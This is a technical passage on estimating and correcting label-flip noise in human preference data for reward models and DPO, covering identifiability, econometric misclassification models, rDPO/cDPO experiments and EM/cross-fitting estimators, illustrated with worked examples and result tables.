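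Identification therefore depends on the reward model's restrictions, and a false restriction produces a wrong estimate of the flip rate. Suppose that annotators like longer answers only up to a point, so that no margin exceeds 2, and that no label is flipped. The better response then never wins more than 88% of the time. A reward that is linear in length cannot level off, so the flip mixture will fit the plateau with a flip rate of up to 12%. A neural network could avoid this error by learning the plateau, but the more freely it can fit each prompt, the closer it comes to the case in which every flip rate fits. A neural reward model does impose restrictions, but they are hard to write down, so it is difficult to say in advance whether a given dataset identifies the flip rate.

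Okabe and colleagues note that they can identify the flip rate only from pairs whose preference probability is away from one half. After fitting the reward, they re-estimate its scale jointly with the flip rate. The two estimates are correlated, so their interval for the flip rate accounts for uncertainty in the scale. They also place a prior on the scale, because its estimate would otherwise go to infinity when the margins separate the labels almost perfectly.

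### What agreement between annotators measures

Repeated labels alone aren't enough to estimate the flip rate without modelling the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators can disagree about a pair even when neither made a mistake, because their intended labels can differ.

Code a label as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second, and let p be the probability that an annotator intends the first. The average intended label is 2p − 1, and flips at rate ε multiply this average by 1 − 2ε. If annotators a and b label the same pairs independently, the expected product of their labels is

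(1 − 2ε_a)(1 − 2ε_b) × the mean of (2p − 1)²,

where the mean is over pairs. The product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree, so the agreement rate is one half plus half of this expression.

Suppose that half of the pairs are obvious, so everyone intends the same label, and the other half are toss-ups. The mean of (2p − 1)² is then 0.5. If both annotators have a flip rate of 5%, they agree on 90.5% of the obvious pairs and 50% of the toss-ups, or about 70% overall. A model that assumes each pair has one true label effectively sets the mean to 1, so the estimated error rate is 18% for each annotator. Even with no flips, the annotators would agree on only 75% of the pairs, and the estimated error rate would be 15%.

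Adding annotators does not remove the ambiguity. With three annotators, dividing one expected product by another cancels the mean and gives the ratio of (1 − 2ε_a) to (1 − 2ε_b), which shows the annotators' relative reliability. The absolute level remains unknown, because the same agreement rates also fit annotators who all flip labels less often on harder pairs. Models with a separate flip rate for each annotator, such as Crowd-BT, need the restrictions on the scores to determine that level. Collecting many labels per pair reveals each pair's label frequency, but this only gives the upper limit on the flip rate from the smallest minority share.

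Showing the same pair twice to the same annotator can work better, at least if choices are random only because of the personal biases in Sun and colleagues' derivation. If those biases are stable, the annotator intends the same label both times, and the two records differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate. For a flip rate of 5%, this is 9.5%. If annotators instead decide afresh each time, some differences reflect changed choices rather than flipped labels, and the formula gives an upper limit on the flip rate. The annotator must also have forgotten the pair. Okabe and colleagues repeated some comparisons with the same rater, without the rater's knowledge, to measure self-consistency.

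Another part of their study shows how varying difficulty complicates the use of agreement rates. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, and a numerical score also gave a preferred answer for each pair. If two experts depart from the score independently with probabilities e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other on a fraction e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the pairs. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the observed disagreement was lower. The experts may share a criterion that the score lacks, or some comparisons may be hard for everyone, so that the experts' errors fall on the same ones. In the example of obvious pairs and toss-ups, without flips, each annotator picks the worse response in 25% of all pairs. Independent errors at that rate would produce 37.5% disagreement, but the annotators actually disagree on 25% of pairs.

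Okabe and colleagues therefore simulated experts who differ in accuracy and find some comparisons harder than others, but share no criterion. In 4–9% of the simulations, at least 44 of the 45 pairs of experts fell below the prediction, so that count is weak evidence of a shared criterion. The average size of the shortfall is better evidence, at 7.5 percentage points for the real experts and 3.6 in the simulations. None of the 400 simulations reached the real value. This supports a shared criterion, although the simulations assume that difficulty can never push a majority of experts towards the wrong answer.

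### The mirror solution

The mirror-image solution of Luo and colleagues' model also exists for a single flip rate, and no amount of data can exclude it. Replace the flip rate ε by 1 − ε and reverse the sign of every margin. The likelihood becomes

(1 − ε) + (2ε − 1)σ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ),

exactly as before. The labels for 17 × 6 are as probable if 102 is the better answer and 10% of labels are flipped as if 112 is the better answer and 90% are flipped. In the closed form for three responses, the same ambiguity appears as the two square roots of 0.64, and the negative root gives ε = 90%.

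Restricting ε to values below one half excludes this solution, but the restriction is an assumption about the annotators that one cannot verify from their labels. The assumption is very safe when a single flip rate applies to the whole dataset. It would most likely fail because a processing error swapped the columns of preferred and rejected responses, and no analysis of the labels alone would reveal that error.

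One has to impose the restriction in the software. Bergin (2008) could not program the corresponding condition and asked for help on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, in a post titled *Misclassification in the dependent variable of a probit model*. Okabe and colleagues write ε = ½σ(a) and let training choose any real number a, which keeps ε between zero and one half.

Restricting the flip rate to below one half is harder to justify when each annotator has a separate reliability, because an annotator who misread the instructions may reverse most labels. If the model allows for such annotators, one can learn from the labels only which annotators agree with each other, and has to assume that the larger or more trusted group is right.

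In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward margin Δ by an annotator's signed trust α, so the probability of a label is σ(αΔ). Negating the rewards and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. They simulated four annotators and repeated the training with 200 random seeds. When all rewards started at zero, training found the correct sign in every run with three reliable annotators and one who systematically preferred the worse response. With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, it found the wrong sign every time. When the rewards started at large random values, training with the reliable majority found the correct sign in only 36% of runs. The majority therefore determines the sign only if training starts from a point that favours neither solution.

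Hosseini and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem with two conditions. Comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through other responses. Annotators with nonzero trust must also be linked, directly or through other such annotators, by pairs that both have labelled and whose two responses have different rewards. The rewards are then determined up to an additive constant and a multiplicative factor, and the trust values up to the inverse of that factor. A negative factor gives the mirror solution. The factor's size is also undetermined, because a trust value scales the rewards, whereas a flip rate limits how high the curve can rise.

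In the policy-learning experiments, no two annotators label the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. The annotators still share one reward network, but Hosseini and colleagues call this an optimisation mechanism, not an identifiability result. If the reward is linear in its features and the features vary enough, each annotator's labels alone determine the product of that annotator's trust value and the reward weights, so the relative trust of two annotators is identifiable without any shared pair.

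### Conditions from econometrics

The standard reference on identification is Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. Their model allows a different error rate in each direction. If α₀ is the probability of recording a true 0 as a 1, and α₁ the probability of recording a true 1 as a 0, the probability of a recorded 1 is

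α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)F(z),

where z is a weighted sum of explanatory variables and F is a known curve, such as the logistic function or the Gaussian curve of a probit model. Setting α₀ = α₁ = ε and z = Δ gives the flip mixture.

Their main condition is α₀ + α₁ < 1, which for equal rates is ε < ½. Hausman (2001) calls this condition relatively weak in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, because it requires only that errors are not so common that on average one cannot tell which outcome occurred. The condition excludes a mirror solution of the same kind, in which α₀ becomes 1 − α₁, α₁ becomes 1 − α₀, and all the weights change sign.

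The condition determines the sign, but separating the error rates from the weights still requires a known F and explanatory variables that vary enough to reveal its shape. Economists usually have a handful of variables whose weights are the same for thousands of people, which restricts the model much more than a neural reward model does. When the positions in a comparison are randomised, one error rate can replace two. Using one rate made a considerable difference in Hug's simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations. When the two true rates were equal but he estimated them separately, every coefficient was less accurate than in an ordinary probit fit that ignored misclassification. With one shared rate, the correction generally became worthwhile once at least 5% of outcomes were wrong, though not for every coefficient and sample size. He also reports that the fitting often failed to converge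 and that success depended strongly on the starting values.

Hausman and colleagues also show that a rank-based method can estimate the weights consistently without a known F or a model of the errors, as long as the recorded outcome still tends to rise with z. By analogy, a reward model's ordering of responses can be identifiable even when the flip rate is not. The error rates are harder to recover, because without a known F they can be estimated only from the levels at which the curve flattens out at extreme values of z.

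The two approaches gave broadly similar results on survey data about job changes. The probit model estimated an error rate of 6% for people who had not changed jobs and 31% for people who had. Without the assumed curve, the estimates were 4% and 40%.

Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proves identification even when F is unknown and the error rates depend on the explanatory variables in unknown ways. This result applies to models in which observations share explanatory variables. It therefore doesn't contradict the result for one pair per prompt, where each response has its own unrestricted reward and observations share no explanatory variables.

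Meyer and Mittag linked surveys about food stamps to administrative records, which allowed a rare test of estimators against known errors. Estimators that assumed the errors were unrelated to the explanatory variables were sensitive to the assumed curve. When the errors were related to those variables, these estimators produced more bias than ignoring the errors did in every case Meyer and Mittag examined. Estimators that used outside information, such as the overall rate of under-reporting, tended to be more robust to a wrong model of the errors.

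## Fixing the flip rate in advance

The developer can choose the flip rate before training and hold it constant in the loss, so it doesn't have to be identifiable from the comparisons. One of the first RLHF papers did this, and rDPO and cDPO also take the flip rate as an input. The drawback is that any error in the chosen rate distorts the learned rewards.

### The 10% assumption in early RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. An average comparison took three to five seconds, so one would expect some mistakes. The paper assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, which is equivalent to a 5% flip rate and keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The stated reason is that people make errors at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero even when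 one clip is far better than the other. The paper lists this assumption among several changes to the basic method that had helped in early experiments.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the assumption of a fixed flip rate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They replaced the model's probability P with 0.9P + 0.05 in the loss, which is the flip mixture with ε = 5%. They did this for a slightly different reason, to stop the reward model from overfitting to mistaken labels, which was a real danger with only a few thousand labels per game.

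Ibarz and colleagues also report that their human annotators made mistakes in 5–10% of labels. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they took a synthetic annotator that prefers the clip with the higher game score and made it mislabel pairs at various rates. Error rates of 5–10% had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. They think this partly explains why human labels worked so badly in that game.

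The assumed flip rate of 5% is at the bottom of the observed range, which seems about right because some mistaken labels come from close calls rather than slips. If mistakes were judged by the game score, some would also reflect a different goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, annotators penalised deaths, which the score does not. The experiments don't show whether the assumption helped, because every run included it in the standard reward model, along with dropout, input noise and two kinds of regularisation.

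Both projects rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation before training the agent on them. This removes the overall scale, so the flip term can only help by correcting the relative sizes of the margins. With 5% flips, an ordinary fit turns true margins of 1 and 4 into 0.89 and 2.65. The larger margin is then about three times the smaller one instead of four times, which rescaling can't correct.

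The flip term also weakens the effect of ties. Annotators could mark two clips as equally good, in which case the loss gives half a label to each direction and pulls the margin towards zero. At a margin of 4, the flip term reduces this pull from 0.48 to 0.11. If errors are flips, this reduction has no good justification, because reversing a tie leaves it a tie. It could matter in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where many pairs contain no reward in either clip.

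Okabe and colleagues' 2026 reward model for crystals also has a flip term, but they estimate the flip rate instead of fixing it.

### Where the number can come from

A developer can check labels for an Atari game against the game's score, but most language-model responses have no score. The closest equivalent is to mix gold questions, which are comparisons with a known answer, among the ordinary comparisons. If one response in each gold question is so much better that no attentive annotator would choose the other, the share of wrong answers estimates the flip rate directly. With 400 gold questions and a true flip rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

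Gold questions have to be very easy for their error rate to be close to the flip rate. At a margin of 3, an annotator who never slips still chooses the worse response 4.7% of the time. With a 5% flip rate, 9.3% of the labels will be wrong, so using this share as the flip rate overestimates it by nearly a factor of two. But annotators may recognise very easy questions and take more care than usual. Such questions may also not produce the slips that come from misreading two long, similar responses.

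Agreement rates are a worse guide to the flip rate because they count sincere differences of opinion as errors. In the earlier example of obvious pairs and toss-ups, a flip rate of 5% looked like an error rate of 18%.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, training with several candidate rates and keeping the one that performs best on held-out comparisons. The held-out labels also contain flips, so the choice of score matters.

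Suppose that annotators intend to choose the first response 90% of the time and the flip rate is 10%, so that 82% of the recorded labels favour it. The correct reward margin gives an average ordinary Bradley–Terry loss of 0.501 per held-out label, while the compressed margin from an ordinary fit gives a lower loss of 0.471. Cross-validation with the ordinary loss is therefore biased towards an assumed flip rate of zero. Scoring with the flip mixture avoids this bias, but every assumed rate below 18% predicts the 82% equally well if the margin is unrestricted. The identification problem remains because cross-validation is a way of learning the rate from the comparisons.

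Accuracy is a safer score because, if flips are independent of the model's errors, a model that predicts a fraction A of the intended labels correctly will predict ε + (1 − 2ε)A of the recorded ones. The model that is more accurate on intended labels is therefore also more accurate on recorded labels, at any flip rate ε below one half. But accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so it can't distinguish between two flip rates that lead to the same ordering and different scales. A clean validation set would solve both problems, though few developers have one.

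The developer knows the rate exactly only when the flips are deliberate. Randomized response, a technique from survey research, protects annotators' privacy by reversing each label with a fixed probability before anyone stores it. The privacy level a limits how much a stored label can reveal: it may be at most e^a times as probable under one intended choice as under the other. With flips, this ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, and setting it equal to e^a gives

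ε = 1/(1 + e^a).

The flip rate ε is 38% at privacy level a = 0.5, 27% at a = 1, 12% at a = 2 and 4.7% at a = 3. Since a = log[(1 − ε)/ε], a label is more likely than not to have been flipped when the reward of the response it rejects exceeds that of the response it prefers by more than a.

Even here, the developer knows only the rate of deliberate flips. If annotators also make mistakes 5% of the time, the total flip rate is 29% instead of 27%, because the factors 1 − 2ε multiply (0.46 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41).

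### What a wrong rate does

Let ε be the true flip rate, ε′ the assumed one, and p the probability that an annotator intends the first response. The recorded labels favour the first response with frequency q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If nothing restricts the margin, the flip mixture fits this frequency exactly, so the fitted margin satisfies

σ(Δ) = (q − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′).

When the true preference probability p is 0.9 and the flip rate ε is 10%, the observed preference probability q is 0.82 and the true margin is 2.20. Assuming a flip rate of 5% gives σ(Δ) = 0.856 and a margin of 1.78, which is closer to the truth than the 1.52 from an ordinary fit. When p = 0.97 and ε = 5%, q is 0.923. Assuming a flip rate of 10% would then require σ(Δ) = 1.03, but σ can't exceed 1, so the fitted margin grows without limit during training. The next table shows the fitted margins when the true flip rate is 10%.

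| Assumed flip rate | True margin 1 | True margin 2 | True margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 12% | 1.06 | 2.21 | no finite value |
| 15% | 1.18 | 2.67 | no finite value |
| 20% | 1.44 | no finite value | no finite value |

Assuming a flip rate ε′ below the true rate ε leaves the margins partly compressed, as if an ordinary model had been fitted to data with a flip rate of (ε − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′). For example, assuming 5% when the true rate is 10% has the same effect as ignoring a flip rate of 5.6%, and it limits the fitted margin to 2.83.

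Overestimating the flip rate does more damage on easy pairs. The fitted margin becomes infinite once the assumed rate ε′ exceeds the share of labels that favour the less popular response. At a true margin of 4 this share is 11.4%, so an overestimate of 1.5 percentage points is enough. Gold questions that aren't easy enough and raw agreement rates both lead to overestimates.

Setting the average gradient of rDPO's unbiased flip-corrected loss to zero gives the same formula for σ(Δ). The table therefore applies to both methods when every pair has its own margin. The methods behave very differently when pairs share parameters, as they do in a real reward model.

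The earlier single-weight example has a true weight of 1, equal numbers of hard pairs (margin 1) and easy pairs (margin 8), and 10% of labels flipped. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are as follows.

| Assumed flip rate | Weight with the flip mixture | Weight with the unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.47 or 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12% | 1.07 | 2.96 |
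| 20% | 1.44 | no finite value |

The unbiased loss is very sensitive to an overestimate here. Assuming a flip rate of 12% instead of 10% nearly triples the weight, and the model then predicts that the better response wins in a hard pair 95% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. This happens because the easy pairs keep pulling the weight upwards however large it becomes. Under the flip mixture, their pull fades as their margins grow, so the hard pairs determine the weight, and the prediction for a hard pair is 74%.

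When the assumed flip rate is too low, training the flip mixture can stop at the worse of two local minima. At an assumed rate of 5%, the loss has local minima at 0.47 and 0.80, and is slightly lower at 0.80. Training that starts from zero, or from the ordinary fit at 0.29, stops at 0.47.

The example also shows why assuming a small fixed flip rate can be safer than assuming none. If no labels are flipped and the developer assumes 5%, the flip mixture gives a weight of 1.14 and predicts 76% for a hard pair. If 5% of labels are flipped and the developer assumes none, the weight is 0.41 and the prediction is 60%. The first error is much smaller, which supports using a fixed rate, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* does, even without a precise estimate of the error rate. The first error stays small only because the dataset contains hard pairs. With easy pairs alone, the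 weight would grow without limit.

### Tests of rDPO and cDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2-large completed the openings of reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward, giving positive reviews higher scores. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of these, and reversed each label with 40% probability. They also trained explicit reward models on the same data and optimised the language model against them with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the mean reward of the resulting reviews after 1,000 training steps for the DPO methods, or after one pass of PPO.

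| Method | No flips, ordinary loss | 40% flips, ordinary loss | 40% flips, label smoothing | 40% flips, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The standard deviation of the individual rewards for DPO with flips is 0.32. It would be the same if 12% of the reviews scored 0 and the rest scored 1, so DPO with flips probably still produced about one negative review in eight.

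The DPO methods rank in the order expected from their unrestricted fits. The intended label always favours the review with the higher score, so after 40% of labels are flipped, 60% of recorded labels favour it. An ordinary fit gives a margin of 0.41. Smoothing with ε = 40% in effect applies the flips a second time, which lowers the predicted preference to 52% and the margin to 0.08. The unbiased loss with the correct rate has no finite best margin, which is right when the intended label always favours the same response. These fits don't explain why smoothing beat the ordinary loss when there was an explicit reward model. Perhaps smoothing reduced overfitting.

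A 40% flip rate is far higher than the 5–10% error rate that Ibarz and colleagues saw. The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset without injected flips, so its true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO with assumed rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and chose 10% because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses. For GPT-2-large, rDPO improved this win rate over the starting model's by 24.3%, compared with 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. For Llama-2-7B, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, respectively.

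The comparison somewhat favours rDPO, which was tested at four flip rates. DPO has no flip rate to tune, and cDPO was run at 10%, the rate that had worked best for rDPO. Test data was also used both to choose the rate and to compare the methods. Since 10% was the lowest rate tried, the best rate may well be lower.

Two papers from 2026 use rDPO and cDPO as baselines for new methods. Luo and colleagues, at Kennesaw State University, gave both baselines the true flip rate, so theirs is the clearest test of what a fixed rate can achieve. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips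 caused no loss. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Injected flips | DPO | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 36.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 29.9 |
| Mean | 40.7 | 45.3 | 36.8 |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. rDPO did better than both, but it made up less of the loss as the flip rate rose: 85% of what DPO lost at a flip rate of 10%, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. Knowing the exact rate was therefore not enough. A likely reason is that the unbiased loss is correct only on average and becomes noisier as the flip rate rises. On IMDb it recovered everything at 40%, but there a single quality, sentiment, decided every comparison, so all 10,000 labels were evidence about the same thing.

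The figures in the table come from models trained on the data twice. After one pass, the DPO, rDPO and cDPO models all scored between 29.3 and 30.4. This makes sense because, until the margins have grown, the three losses differ only in the size of the training step.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same baselines on safety in *CompassDPO*. They trained on about 26,900 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled by which response is safer. They report a win rate judged by GPT-4.1 mini and an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that elicit an answer that an automatic judge rates unsafe.

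With the original labels and Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 82.1% for rDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 59.5% for cDPO. The attack success rates, according to one judge, were 6.6%, 26.6% and 37.9% respectively. These differences are large for a dataset without injected flips. rDPO must have assumed a positive flip rate, because at zero it is identical to DPO. Either many of the original labels are wrong, or rDPO helped for a reason unrelated to flips. It always favours larger margins, which moves the model further in the direction of the majority of labels, and this may be better on a safety dataset.

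Liu and colleagues also reversed some of the training labels for a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B. The attack success rates below come from the same judge as before.

| Injected flips | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, rDPO | Win rate, cDPO | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, rDPO | Attack success, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| 10% | 45.1 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 60.8 | 59.0 | 66.2 |
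| 20% | 43.2 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 67.0 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 43.0 | 42.7 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.3 |

If rDPO works by correcting flips, its advantage over DPO should grow as flips become more common. The attack success rates fit this reasonably well, since rDPO is slightly worse than DPO when there are no flips and 3 to 5 points better at the two highest flip rates. The win rates don't fit, because rDPO leads by 2.3 points without flips and by only about 1 point with them. However, this model is not a very sensitive test, because supervised fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 41.1%, so DPO had gained only about 3 points that flipped labels could take away.

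### Tests of the flip mixture itself

None of these experiments used the flip mixture to train a language model. Chowdhury and colleagues write down its likelihood but test only the smoothed and unbiased losses. Luo and colleagues test it in simulations and call it the Copas likelihood. The simulated reward is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, there are 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, and the intended labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They chose each method's flip rate from a short list, using a validation set with clean labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights as a fraction of the size of the true weights. An ordinary fit has an error of 0.162 when the flipped labels are corrected.

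| True flip rate | Ordinary loss | Flip mixture | Unbiased loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.311 | 0.445 | 0.239 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.443 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.303 | 0.612 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.436 | 0.756 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.884 |

The flip mixture had a smaller error than the unbiased loss at every flip rate, though usually not by much. Nearly all of the improvement over the ordinary loss was in the scale of the weights. Random flips don't bias the direction of the weights when the features are Gaussian, as they were here. The average error in direction was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who only wants to rank responses would have gained very little.

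When the training labels contained no flips, the flip mixture had nearly twice the error of the ordinary loss. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of a positive flip rate. The candidate rates evidently did not include zero, which would otherwise have scored best on the clean validation labels. The added error on data without flips therefore depends on how small a rate the developer is willing to assume.

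The flip mixture had a much clearer advantage when the flips affected only easy comparisons. Luo and colleagues simulated this by reversing 5% or 10% of all labels, chosen from pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. The estimated direction of the weights was off by 8.6 degrees with the ordinary loss, 8.4 with the unbiased loss and 5.3 with the flip mixture, compared with 4.5 when the labels were correct. The flip mixture helps here because it gives very little weight to labels that strongly contradict the rewards, and wrong labels on easy pairs contradict them most strongly. It helps even though its assumption of a constant flip rate is false, since close pairs have no flips.

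## Learning one flip rate from the comparisons

A developer without gold questions or clean validation labels can treat the flip rate as one more parameter and estimate it together with the rewards. The calculations are simple, but the estimate is accurate only if the rewards are. The estimate is close to zero if the reward model has memorised its training labels, and too high if the model makes confident mistakes.

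### Joint gradient descent and expectation–maximization

Joint gradient descent adds one real number a to the reward model's parameters and sets the flip rate to ε = ½σ(a). For example, a = −1.39 gives a flip rate of 10%. Each training step then works as follows.

1. Compute the margin Δ and the flip-mixture likelihood q of every label in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average of −log q with respect to the reward model's parameters and a.
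3. Move all of them a small step downhill.

The derivative of log q with respect to ε is (1 − 2σ(Δ))/q, which equals (τ − ε)/[ε(1 − ε)], where τ is the flip posterior. A label therefore raises the estimated rate if τ exceeds ε, which happens whenever the current rewards contradict the label. The rate stops changing when the average flip posterior equals ε.

Expectation–maximization (EM) is a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is whether each label was flipped. EM starts from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and a guess for ε, then repeats three steps.

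1. Compute the flip posterior τ of every label from the current rewards and flip rate.
2. Refit the rewards with the ordinary loss, weighting each recorded label by 1 − τ and its reverse by τ.
3. Set ε to the mean of the flip posteriors from step 1.

If each refit fully minimizes its loss, no round lowers the likelihood. The process then settles where the mean of τ equals ε, as gradient descent does.

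Suppose 1,000 comparisons all have a known margin of 4, and 114 labels contradict it, the number expected at a flip rate of 10%. Starting from a guess of 20%, the contradicting labels get a flip posterior of 93% and the others 0.5%, so the new estimate is 11.0%. The next two rounds give 10.1% and 10.0%. If the margins are all 1 instead, and the number of contradicting labels is again what a 10% flip rate would produce, the same three rounds give 18.5%, 17.3% and 16.3%. Close pairs contain little information about flips, so each estimate stays near the previous one, and a developer who stops after a few rounds may report an estimate that mostly reflects the initial guess.

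Refitting a neural network to convergence in every round takes a lot of compute, so the usual shortcut is to take a few gradient steps per round. With a single step per round, the two methods become nearly the same, because the weighted gradient in EM equals the gradient of the flip mixture. Both can also get stuck in the same local minima.

### Why memorised labels hide flips

Both methods estimate ε from labels that contradict the rewards, but if the network is flexible enough to fit each label separately, no such labels remain. Suppose the true flip rate is 10%, but the network has reached a margin of 4 in favour of every recorded label. With ε at 10%, each label has a flip posterior of 0.2%, so EM sets ε to 0.2%. Each further round divides ε by about 55. In joint gradient descent, every label pushes a downwards, so ε also drifts towards zero.

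The decline reinforces itself. As the estimated flip rate ε falls, the remaining contradicted labels pull harder, so the network fits more of them and the estimate falls again. For example, a label at Δ = −4 has a pull of 0.12 when ε is 10%, but 0.63 when ε is 1%. Stopping early interrupts the loop, but then the estimate depends on when training stops. A fixed flip rate avoids the loop, which is a reason to train with one even if the developer also wants an estimate.

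Okabe and colleagues measured the effect on part of their expert labels, using a reward network that fits its training comparisons almost perfectly. They estimated a flip rate of 6.8% on comparisons the network had trained on and 30.4% on comparisons it had not. Both figures come from a crude approximation of the margin that inflates the estimate, so neither is accurate.

### Cross-fitting

The remedy is to estimate the flip rate only on labels the reward model did not train on. Cross-fitting does this without setting any comparisons aside permanently.

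1. Divide the comparisons into, say, five folds, keeping all labels for the same pair in one fold.
2. Fit the rewards on four of the folds.
3. Compute the margins of the comparisons in the fifth.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds held out, and estimate the flip rate from the held-out margins.

The reward model can't have memorised the held-out flips, so they contradict its predictions. But its predictions are less accurate on held-out pairs, and a confident mistake looks just like a flip. If the model confidently misranks a fraction e of the pairs, labels will contradict it at a rate of e + ε − 2eε. With e = 10%, the estimate would be about 14% if the true flip rate ε were 5%, and 10% if there were no flips.

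An overfitted reward model also tends to produce margins that are too large. Suppose the flip rate is zero and the true margin is 2, but the model gives 4. The lower-reward response wins 11.9% of the time instead of the predicted 1.8%, and fitting the flip mixture attributes the difference to a flip rate of 10.5%. Multiplying all the held-out margins by a common factor, estimated along with ε, can correct this if the margins vary enough to distinguish a smaller scale from flips. Rescaling does not help with wrong predictions that are as confident as the correct ones.

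### Experts' comparisons of crystals

Okabe and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on human labels. They showed researchers the band structures (diagrams of the energies electrons can have) of two crystals and asked which had the flatter band near the Fermi level, roughly the highest energy electrons occupy. Flat bands are a possible sign of unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Leaving out ties, the training set has 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons. The reward model is a copy of a network trained to generate crystals, with an output that gives each crystal one number.

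Okabe and colleagues estimate the flip rate, ε, in stages, so that each fold requires only one fit of the reward network. They first train the rewards and ε jointly on four folds, with a prior mean of 10% for ε. They then discard this estimate of ε and freeze the rewards. On the held-out comparisons, they re-estimate the reward scale and compute a posterior for ε that averages over plausible values of the scale. They stop training at the same epoch in every fold, because choosing the best epoch on validation data would stop each fold at a different point.

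In place of −log q they use a normalised Hölder score,

{1 + γ[q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ)] − (1 + γ)q^γ} / γ,

with γ = 0.3. As γ approaches zero, this becomes −log q. For any positive γ, the average score is still lowest when q equals the true frequency of the label, so the score introduces no bias if the model is right. What changes is how much each label counts. Compared with −log q, the score multiplies a label's pull by

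(1 + γ)[q^γ(1 − q) + q(1 − q)^γ].

For γ = 0.3, this factor is 1.06 when q is 50%, 0.71 when q is 10% or 90%, and 0.57 when q is 5% or 95%. Comparisons with confident predictions therefore count for less, whether or not the label agrees. This limits how far a few overconfident predictions can distort the estimate. It also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the pairs with large margins provide the information about the flip rate.

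Because the score is not a log-likelihood, the weight of the data relative to the prior has to be chosen. Okabe and colleagues set this weight, called the temperature, so that the posterior's width matches an estimate of the sampling error.

They tested the estimator on 2,714 comparisons labelled by the bandwidth score, a formula that measures how flat the flattest band near the Fermi level is. They reversed a known fraction of these labels at random and estimated the flip rate in two ways, which differ only in how they compute the margin.

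| Injected flip rate | Estimate, difference of rewards | Estimate, cruder margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With the difference of rewards, the first three estimates are within 1.6 percentage points of the truth. The fourth is almost 8 points too high, although its 95% interval contains the true rate of 20%. The estimate for the data without flips could not have been exactly zero, because the posterior covers only positive rates.

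The cruder margin comes from Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for models that generate data by removing noise step by step. Such a model can't easily compute the probability of a finished crystal, so Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-probability ratio with a difference in denoising errors at one randomly chosen step. This makes the margin noisy, so it can strongly contradict a correct label. Without any injected flips, the cruder margin gave 193 comparisons a flip posterior above 95%, while the difference of rewards gave none above 33%. The flip rates learned with the cruder margin are 18 to 21 points too high throughout.

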